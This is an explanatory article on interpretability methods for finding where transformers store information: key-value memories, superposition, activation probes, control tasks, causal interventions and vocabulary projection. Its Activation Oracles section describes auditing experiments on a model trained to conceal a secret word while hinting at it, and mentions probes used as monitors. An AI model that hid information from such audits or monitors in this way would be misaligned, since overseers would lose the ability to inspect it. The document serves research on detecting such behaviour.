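# Probing weight matrices to find where neural networks store information

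## Weights, activations and what it means to locate information

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. For a large language model, that task is predicting the next word of a text. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they do not set the weights by hand, so nobody can look up where a finished model stores a given fact or skill.

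A neural network's weights are arranged in rectangular tables, or matrices. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have spent years trying to find out which matrices hold a particular piece of information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, how a verb agrees with its subject, or a hidden behaviour that somebody inserted during training. Anyone who wants to correct a false fact, delete a dangerous one or check a model for sabotage would like to know where to look. But "the information is in this matrix" can mean at least four different things, and an experiment can support one of them without bearing on the other three.

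### Matrices, activations and the residual stream

A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers that turns one vector (an ordered list of numbers) into another. A matrix with two rows and three columns takes in three numbers and returns two, each a weighted sum of the three inputs, with one row of the matrix supplying the weights. After training, the matrix stays the same for every input. An activation is a vector that the network computes while processing a particular input, and it changes with the input. Many experiments observe activations to support claims about weights, and the inference from activations to weights needs its own justification.

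Current language models are mostly transformers, a design from 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix assigns a vector to each token. From then on every token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and at any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions (numbers per token) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. If h is the stream vector on entry to a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

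```
h'     = h  + Attention(h)
h_next = h' + MLP(h')
```

and hands h_next to the following layer. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the model's prediction.

The attention layer moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose match decides how much weight each token receives. The value matrix extracts a vector from every token, and the output matrix adds the weighted sum of those vectors to the stream of the current token. In "The capital of France is", a head could carry information about France to the position of "is", where the model produces the next word.

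The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) treats each token separately. In the formula that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, it computes

```
MLP(h) = W2 · σ(W1 · h + b1) + b2
```

W1 turns the stream vector into a longer one, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each number in it separately. The original choice for σ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of σ are the activations of the layer's neurons, and W2 converts them back into a vector of the stream's size. The vectors b1 and b2 are learned constants. Newer models use more elaborate versions, such as the gated layers of Llama 3, but still lengthen the vector and then shorten it again.

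### The key-value picture

In the classic design, MLP layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and for some years their role was unclear. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these layers act as a memory. In this view, each row of W1 is a key and the matching column of W2 is its value. When the stream vector points in roughly the same direction as a key, the corresponding neuron activates strongly, and the layer adds that neuron's value to the stream in proportion to the activation.

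They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. For a random sample of 160 keys, they collected the 25 text snippets that activated each key most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns among them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key responded to text ending in a time range, another to text about TV shows. But a layer's output usually combined many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the word that the layer's whole output ranked highest differed from the top word of every individual memory in it.

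One matrix can also store pairs without any neurons in the middle, an idea that goes back to Teuvo Kohonen's work in 1972. To store a pair, multiply each number of the value by each number of the key, which gives a small table, and add that table to the matrix. A toy example shows what happens as pairs accumulate. Let keys have three numbers and values two, and store two facts:

- Paris → France: key (1, 0, 0), value (1, 0)
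- Tokyo → Japan: key (0, 1, 0), value (0, 1)

The sum of the two tables is

```
W = [ 1  0  0 ]
    [ 0  1  0 ]
```

Multiplying W by the Paris key gives (1, 0), which is exactly France. Now add Rome → Italy, with key (0.6, 0, 0.8) and value (−1, 0). Its table has −0.6, 0, −0.8 in the top row and zeros below, so the matrix becomes

```
W = [ 0.4  0  -0.8 ]
    [ 0    1   0   ]
```

| City | Stored value | Output before adding Rome | Output after adding Rome |
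|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Tokyo | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Rome | (−1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |

Paris still points towards France, and Rome towards Italy, but each at strength 0.4 instead of 1. This happens because their keys overlap. Multiplying the two keys number by number and adding up the products gives 0.6, so the Paris key also activates the Rome pair at 0.6 of full strength, which leaves 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The same happens to Rome in reverse. Tokyo's key is at right angles to both of the others, so Tokyo loses no strength. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives the general rule that looking up one key returns its own value plus a noise term, which is the sum of all the other values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the one in use.

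A test that checks only which country matches best would miss the damage, because the Paris output still scores highest against France. It scores 0.4 against France, 0 against Japan and −0.4 against Italy.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives how many random key-value pairs a d × d matrix can store before a wrong answer outscores the right one. The right answer's score is about 1. Each wrong answer's score is random with a typical size of √n/d, where n is the number of pairs, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times that. The largest wrong score therefore reaches 1 when d² = 2n ln n. The paper proves that this is the exact limit for large matrices, beyond which no choice of entries gets every pair right. For d = 1,024, the formula gives a little under 50,000 pairs, or nearly fifty per dimension. If the output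 must reliably reproduce the stored value, not just score it above the alternatives, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* estimates a lower limit of roughly one pair per dimension of the key. Real keys are not random, so neither number carries over directly to a language model.

### Superposition, and why a concept is usually a direction

The toy matrix's output represents three countries with only two numbers, so the countries can't each have their own axis, and Italy ends up as the exact opposite of France. Interpretability researchers call this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents. On the input side, the three keys overlap only because of the choice of Rome's key, and they could have been at right angles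 to one another. With a fourth city, some overlap would be unavoidable.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce superposition by itself. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it kept more than two. In slightly larger versions, the extra features first appeared as opposite pairs, like France and Italy above, and then in more complicated geometric arrangements as the features became rarer still. Rarity helps because overlapping features seldom occur together, and ReLU can remove the small amounts of noise that remain.

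This is one reason a concept usually corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a single neuron. Peter Hase, an interpretability researcher, illustrated the idea with stripes in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. If you run images with and without stripes through a vision model and train a classifier to separate the two sets of activations, you often find a direction that measures how stripy an image is, and that direction isn't aligned with any one neuron. A layer of 784 neurons can hold 1,000 such directions if they are spread far enough apart to limit interference.

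A second reason, unrelated to crowding, applies to the residual stream. If you rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that connects to it, the model would behave identically, so the individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Individual neurons in the MLP layer do, because σ acts on each one separately, and a concept may well line up with one neuron. Often it does not, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things, called polysemantic neurons, are common.

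Recent work has weakened the case against neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example "are" after "The parents". About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the behaviour. That is as compact as the sets they found with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation with just a few of them. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when they used neurons from the middle of the MLP layer than when they used numbers from its output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similarly small gap for the key-value memories themselves. The description "a direction, not a neuron" is therefore safest for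 the residual stream and layer outputs.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that features at right angles to one another also produce polysemantic neurons if they don't line up with the neuron axes. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition assume features are rare and unrelated to each other, which is often not true of features in real text. Some concepts also do not correspond to a single direction.

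### What people mean by "matrix probing"

The term "matrix probing" has no agreed meaning. Numerical mathematicians use it precisely, for a way to reconstruct an unknown matrix. They assume that the matrix is a mixture of known building blocks, multiply it by a random vector and solve for the proportions, as in *Matrix probing and its conditioning* (2011). *Compressed Absorbing Boundary Conditions for the Helmholtz Equation* (2014) notes that a single multiplication can be enough where the assumption holds. Work on neural networks uses the term but not this method.

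Interpretability researchers speak loosely of probing matrices. The summary of TWIML AI's podcast episode *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in LLMs with Peter Hase* (April 2024) lists "how matrices are probed by interpretability researchers" as a topic, alongside two schools of thought on how language models store knowledge. The phrase could refer to any of four practices.

The most common way to locate information in a neural network is to probe its activations. Researchers run many inputs through the model, collect the vectors that a matrix produces, and train a small classifier to predict some property of the input from them. Another way is to study the matrix itself, without running any inputs, by multiplying it with vectors whose meaning is already known or by splitting it into simpler parts. *Visualizing Weights*, a 2021 article in the journal Distill, compares weights to the instructions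 of a compiled computer program. An entry in the matrix means little until somebody has worked out what the matrix's inputs and outputs represent, just as a programmer reverse engineering a compiled program first has to work out what the registers hold.

Researchers can also train probes on the matrices of many networks, treating each model as one data point. The ProbeX method, from *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024), predicts which categories were in a model's training data from the weights of one hidden layer. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) instead use "probes" to mean learned inputs, which they pass through each model before training a predictor on the outputs. Finally, researchers intervene by deleting part of a matrix, restoring an activation or overwriting some weights, and then see what changes in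 the model's answers.

### Four claims in one sentence

Each practice supports a different meaning of "the information is in this matrix". The information may be decodable from the matrix's output, readable from its entries, needed (the model fails without the matrix), or editable (changing the matrix changes the information). The final, three-city version of the toy matrix shows how much these meanings differ.

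The three cities are decodable from W's output. A classifier can tell them apart without error, since the first number is positive for Paris and negative for Rome, and only Tokyo has a non-zero second number. But a classifier on the input would do just as well, because the three keys already differ. Trained on country labels, it would answer "France" to the Paris key without using W. The same thing happens in full-size models. In an experiment on Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could tell spatial problems from logical ones at every layer, so it did not indicate where the model handles the difference. Interventions had an effect only in one early region.

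The information is readable if you have the right vectors. For example, multiplying W by the Rome key gives a result that points to Italy. Without those vectors, the entries are hard to interpret. The 0.4 in the top left corner is 1 from Paris minus 0.6 from Rome, and matches neither fact. The same table is also the sum of just two pairs, one with key (0.4, 0, −0.8) and value (1, 0), the other with key (0, 1, 0) and value (0, 1), so you can't tell from the entries alone that the table was built from three facts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general form of this problem, in which an analysis correctly identifies a set of dimensions but then assigns meanings to particular directions within it, though the evidence fits other choices of direction equally well.

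To find out whether W is needed, set its top row to zero. Paris and Rome both go, and Tokyo survives. In a full network the outcome also depends on everything else, because if some other layer stores Paris → France too, the model may answer correctly without W, and the test will miss a fact that W does hold. Being needed and being decodable come apart in both directions:

- *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth early on, yet removing the directions the probes had found made almost no difference. Cutting a single attention connection, the one to the most recent unclosed bracket, wrecked performance.
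- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) looked at vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image flipped the model's count, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer the probes did well and swapping had no effect.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features closest to the direction of a probe that separates true from false statements were not necessarily the ones the model's answers depended on.

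The remaining criterion is whether a fact is editable, but a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored beforehand. In the toy example, the Rome key produced (0.6, 0), or France, before Rome → Italy was added and Italy afterwards, even though the original matrix contained nothing about Rome. Hase and colleagues found a similar problem in real language models in 2023. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) summarises their result as showing that editing success and localisation were uncorrelated.

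Edits also have side effects, which depend on the edit as much as on the matrix. Suppose somebody restores Rome to full strength by adding another 0.6 of the same pair. The top row becomes (0.04, 0, −1.28). The reading for Rome is now 1, but the reading for Paris has dropped to 0.04. A top row of (1, 0, −2) would have given the right readings for all three cities, but an editor would have needed to know about Paris to choose it.

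Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one, but it may still not reveal what a component contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five attention heads in the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Deleting them cut the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about six and a half times less likely, while the largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. The kind of task could be decoded from the heads' activations, and restoring the leading head's activation while the model processed the question recovered 82% of the loss. Quirke then tested whether this head carries the instruction to add by moving its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from another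 subtraction question raised it by 1.338. The head therefore seems to carry something broad about the context, not addition.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of 15 model-task combinations, across three models, and no head he tested passed every stage. In a positive control with a simpler kind of prompt, the method did recover states known to be portable. These models may still hold the instruction to add in components or settings he did not test.

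## Probes trained on activations

Activation probes are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in work with these probes between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued the properties they could extract layer by layer, such as syntactic categories, the roles that words play, and sentence length.

### Training a probe

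Suppose you want to know whether a model represents verb tense. You collect a few thousand sentences and label each verb 1 if it is in the past tense and 0 if it isn't. Then you run the sentences through the model and store one activation h per verb, say the residual stream after layer 10 at the verb's position. The model's weights stay frozen. The probe is

```
p = sigmoid(w · h + b)
```

where w has one number for each dimension of h, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability of past tense. With w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts only w and b. For properties with more than two values, such as parts of speech, the probe has one vector of weights per value and picks the highest score.

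Researchers judge a probe by its accuracy on examples it did not train on, compared with what guessing would achieve. If 80% of the verbs are in the past tense, 80% accuracy is no better than always guessing past tense. High accuracy means that some direction in the activations separates the two groups.

To locate information in a network, researchers train the same probe on the residual stream after every layer, on the output of each attention head, or on the neurons of each MLP layer, and look for where accuracy rises or peaks. With many probes, a peak can arise by chance. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 probes, and on a test set of 200 balanced examples, the best of them would score about 61% even if no head carried any information. Testing the best probe again on new examples corrects for this.

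### Probing on both sides of a matrix

Comparing probes just before and after a component seems to show what the component adds. If a probe cannot find a property in the vector that enters an MLP layer but finds it easily in the layer's output, the layer presumably added it.

A linear probe on the output of a weight matrix W computes w · (Wh), which is also a linear probe on the input h, with different weights. In the three-city matrix from the previous section, a probe with w = (1, 0) on the output gives exactly the same scores as a probe with w = (0.4, 0, −0.8) on the input. The best possible linear probe on a matrix's output therefore never beats the best possible one on its input. A probe trained on the output sometimes does beat one trained on the input, because the matrix can amplify a faint signal that a probe with few examples would miss. Inside an MLP layer, only the function σ between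 W1 and W2 can make something linearly decodable that wasn't already.

The comparison becomes much more useful if the test cases are new to the probe. Take the toy matrix again, but store Lyon → France in place of Rome → Italy, with key (0, 0, 1):

```
W = [ 1  0  1 ]
    [ 0  1  0 ]
```

A probe for "is in France" can also be trained on only Lyon and Tokyo, then tested on Paris. On the input side, the Paris key is at right angles to both training keys, so the probe has learned nothing about it and, with b = 0, outputs exactly 0.5. On the output side, the matrix maps both Paris and Lyon to (1, 0), so the probe classifies Paris as in France. The matrix contributes the connection between the two cities. If Paris had been in the training set, a probe on the input would have done just as well, as it did with the three cities.

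In a real transformer, the residual stream carries its earlier contents forward, so the information in the activations before and after a layer overlaps heavily. The usual way to measure what the layer added is to subtract the probe's accuracy before the layer from its accuracy after. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can go wrong. A layer's output might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this output would score worse than one on the plain word embedding. The subtraction would then give a negative number, even though the layer had added exactly the information the embedding lacked.

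"Conditional probing: measuring usable information beyond a baseline" (Hewitt et al., 2021) trains one probe on the baseline vector and the new vector side by side, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the new vector. The difference between the two probes' performance measures only what the new vector adds. The paper tests this method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two further layers. Subtracting the performance of a probe on the embeddings from that of a separate probe on each later layer gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first and 0.16 for the second. With the embeddings included in both probes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from the second one losing information that was already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, part-of-speech information seemed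 to fade in the later layers, but the part that the embeddings did not contain lasted much deeper.

### Trees and single neurons

A probe can also test for a particular geometry. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether activations contain whole parse trees, the diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", "cabinet" stands right next to "rattle" but is further from it in the tree than "keys" is. They looked for a matrix B that makes distances between vectors match distances in the tree:

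```
d(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²  ≈  number of tree links between words i and j
```

"A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations" (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) uses a matrix B to predict the distance between two words in a sentence's parse tree, measured as the number of links between them. The prediction is the squared length of B(h_i − h_j), where h_i and h_j are the activations of the two words. Training adjusts B to reduce the average gap between the predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. B belongs to the probe and is not one of the model's weight matrices. The test joins the words of new sentences using the predicted distances and counts how many links match the true tree. For layer 15 of BERT-large, a transformer with 1,024 numbers per token, 82.5% of the links were right. Linking each word to the next got 48.9%, and the best untrained baseline, ELMo's embeddings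 passed through a layer of random weights, got 59.8%.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in B, and accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 rows. So the tree information seems to occupy a small part of the activation space. They accept that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better. They kept the probe simple to test for one specific structure, because a more flexible probe's success would not show how the activations encode the tree.

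Sparse probes try to narrow the location down to individual neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to at most k neurons from an MLP layer. Finding the best k neurons is hard because even a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons and repeatedly discarded the ones with the smallest weights. They probed for over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

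In early layers, many features were spread over neurons that each responded to many unrelated things. For example, three neurons in one layer all activated on the phrase "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, but their summed activation separated "social security" from nearly everything else, as superposition predicts. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Fixing the French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about forty times as many neurons, switching off one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

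The same study gives examples of neurons whose function is easy to misidentify. Some neurons that looked like detectors of athletes in particular sports responded to all words connected with the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. Another neuron appeared to recognise the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 out of 1. By raw count, though, titles made up less than half of what activated it. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in random text that they hardly showed up in the summary statistics.

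### The same fact in a different place

Language models trained on internet text are poorly suited to studying storage, because nobody knows exactly which sentences they have seen. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. The standard model had 124 million parameters and learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly.

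They then asked how early in a biography a linear probe could identify a fact such as the person's employer. They froze the model apart from a very small trainable adjustment to its embeddings, and placed probes on the last layer at the word just before each of the six facts. They trained the probes on half of the people and tested them on the rest, so memorising names would not help. This is the Lyon and Paris test on a large scale. Anything a probe finds about the employer before the biography names it must come from the weights.

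When each person had one biography and the sentences always came in the same order, the probes identified the employer only about 2% of the time, roughly chance, at positions before the word immediately preceding it. At that word, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five differently worded biographies per person and shuffled sentences, the probes were 99.9% accurate at the first position, before the text had mentioned any of the six facts.

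| Biographies for each person | Probe identifies the employer before any fact appears | Questions answered correctly about new people |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five shuffles of one wording | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The accuracy of a second kind of probe, given only the person's name, closely tracked these scores.

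The proposed explanation is that the fixed-order model links the employer to everything that came before it, so it learns that the person with this name, born on this date, who studied this subject at that university, works at Meta. Shuffling leaves the name as the only thing that predicts the employer in every version.

Both models store the fact in their weights, since both complete the sentence correctly. But someone who probed only at the name would conclude that the fixed-order model had never learned it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing. The position where a probe succeeds depends on how the training text was written, including text about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with varied biographies, accuracy on questions about the original group, who had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the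 probes found that group's facts at earlier positions.

These models are small and the texts are artificial. Real facts often appear in many wordings, which is the favourable case. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted the same biographies to study the course of training, partly because no fact in them can be derived from another. It also relies on varied wording so that models gain knowledge instead of memorizing by rote.

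### How much of the work the probe does

A probe with enough parameters of its own can learn a task from almost any input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

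| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On the real tags, the linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units were almost equally accurate. The larger probe also got 92.8% of the random tags right, so its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

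Selectivity can also change a conclusion about where information is stored. Earlier studies found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for predicting parts of speech, and probes on the first layer are 0.6 points more accurate. But probes on the second layer are 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the tag. If so, comparing accuracy partly measured how well each layer preserves the word itself.

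Some controls now test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, and subtracted their AUROC (the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one, with 0.5 for guessing) from that of the original probes. The difference averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and it was positive for all 50 probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses the original random-tag control.

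The method has its critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompting and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests pointed the opposite way. The method assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on the control task. This is doubtful because the activations contain the word's identity, which is all the random tags depend on. High control accuracy may therefore partly reflect how accessible the word is in the network. This does not answer the objection to the 1,000-unit probe, but it is a reason not to rank probes by small differences in selectivity.

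Another option is to penalise the probe for its complexity. Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, counts the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe that predicts them, so a larger probe scores better only if its predictions save more bits than its extra complexity adds. The concern behind both methods has grown since. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a flexible enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement almost any algorithm of interest.

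### Correlated cues and unused information

A simple probe with good controls can still detect the wrong feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples contain no other political text, the probe may learn to detect political text in general. If they are random words, which rarely refer to people, it may learn to detect any person. The remedy is to choose negative examples that share every obvious cue except the one in question, but nobody can list all the cues in advance. A control task with random labels doesn't reveal the problem, because a probe that detects political text would still do badly on the random labels and so look selective.

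The other gap is between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. The previous section described networks where the two came apart in both directions. To close the gap, researchers intervene along the direction that the probe has found. Amnesic probing deletes it:

```
h_new = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) · w
```

Deleting the component along the probe's direction w = (1, 0) changes the activation (3, 4) to (0, 4), and the probe then returns the same score for every input. If the model's behaviour gets worse, the deleted direction mattered. Other directions usually carry traces of the property too, so researchers train a new probe on what remains, delete its direction, and repeat. They can also copy the component along w from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output shifts accordingly.

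Neither test is conclusive. Deleting a direction can damage other features that overlap with it, and it can leave some of the information behind. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Even a probe that passes all of this does not identify the matrix that stores a fact, because an activation mixes the input with what the weights supply. If a model reads "Maria works at Siemens. Her employer is", a probe will find Siemens at the last word because attention heads copied the name from earlier in the text, though no weight matrix stores anything about Maria. When the weights do supply a fact, the residual stream carries it forward, so probes succeed at every later layer until something overwrites it. The layer where accuracy first rises is a better candidate, but an MLP layer may have looked up the fact several layers earlier, at another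 token, before an attention head copied it to this one. Allen-Zhu and Li's design rules out copying from the text, but it shows only at which word the fact becomes available, not which of the twelve layers supplied it. Researchers developed causal tracing, which restores single activations in a run on a corrupted input, to get closer to identifying the layer.

Recent reviews disagree about what probing can show. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists probing as one of six families of localising methods, and defines localising as finding the causal components responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues argue that a probe on its own generally provides no mechanistic understanding and is best used to suggest hypotheses for causal tests. They accept probing as evidence that information is present and as a way to compare layers, but not as evidence that the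 model uses the information. Nor do they accept low accuracy as evidence that the information is absent. They ask for control-task baselines, the simplest probe that works, a causal test, accuracy across all layers rather than just the peak, and results repeated over several random seeds and data splits. This stricter position fits the experiments better, since researchers developed amnesic probing and patching because a probe alone does not settle the causal question.

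Some applications of probes don't require knowing whether the network itself uses the signal a probe detects. A monitor that flags dangerous behaviour, or a probe that judges answers people cannot check, may only need a signal that stays reliable on new inputs.

### Activation Oracles

An ordinary probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so studying both tense and politics takes two labelled datasets and two probes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a much more general kind of probe called an Activation Oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English.

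The oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the stored activations to the oracle's residual stream at those positions, in its first layer. The prompt also states which layer of the original model they came from. The training data combine three kinds of task:

- questions about how a model will behave, using activations from conversations in which it had instructions such as to act like a pirate
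- yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets
- guessing the text that came before or after the word from which an activation was taken, which needs no labelling and so can draw on any text

The main tests were auditing tasks, which aim to uncover something that extra training has put into a model. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers took the activations at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn and asked the oracle for the secret word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks. The exception was a task where ordinary prompting could get the model to reveal its secret. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original model, not the altered ones. In a further test, they had some success at describing how an altered model's activations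 differed from the original's. Increasing the amount and variety of training data improved performance across four models, the largest of which were Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

An oracle has billions of parameters, so Hewitt and Liang's concern about probes with 1,000 hidden units applies to it far more strongly. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations represent several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess where people come from might combine the clues itself and output "Irish" as if the model's activations had contained it. At worst, it might make up a plausible answer. Each answer also takes more computation than producing the activation did.

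Barez and colleagues report that such shortcuts are severe and common in existing systems of this kind. For instance, an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that text, so its answer may be correct without revealing anything about what the model had computed. Training on text reconstruction presumably makes this easier. The audits are less exposed to this problem than most tests, since the secret word was never in the prompt and must have come from the altered model's weights. But even there, a correct answer shows only that the secret had reached that activation, and an oracle cannot identify which matrix it came from.

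## Reading a single weight matrix without running the model

Probes need inputs, and they can find a property only if somebody has collected examples of it. Reading the weights directly would avoid both problems, because weights stay the same for every input. But a column of an MLP layer's output matrix W2 is an unlabeled list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at it that it relates to France, for example. To interpret the column, researchers multiply it by vectors whose meaning they already know, most obviously the vectors the model uses for its own vocabulary.

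### Vocabulary projection

The unembedding matrix, here called E, has one row per token and turns the final stream vector into token scores. Every MLP layer adds its output to the same stream, so researchers can take a single value vector v (a column of W2) and score it as if it were the final stream vector:

```
scores = E v
```

Suppose E had only three rows: France = (1, 0), Japan = (0, 1) and Italy = (−1, 0). A value vector (0.8, 0.1) would give these rows scores of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.8, so it raises France and lowers Italy whenever its neuron activates. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, there are about 50,000 scores, and researchers read the tokens with the highest scores.

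An attention head connects pairs of tokens, so it gives tables instead of a list. Placing its query and key matrices between embeddings gives one table, and placing its value and output matrices there gives another:

```
attention table = E (W_Qᵀ W_K) Eᵀ    how strongly the row's token attends to the column's
content table   = E (W_O W_V) Eᵀ     how much attending to the column's token raises the row's
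```

GPT-2 uses the same matrix E for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the end, so E can stand on both sides. The three-city matrix from the first section, placed between the country vectors and the city keys, gives a small content table:

| | Paris | Tokyo | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The largest entry in each column is the one for the right country. The 0.4s come from interference between Paris and Rome. The same table for GPT-2 would have about 2.5 billion entries, so people look only at the largest ones.

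Elhage and colleagues read such tables in 2021 for models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. Geva and others then showed that MLP value vectors in larger transformers could be interpreted through E. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to MLP keys and all four attention matrices.

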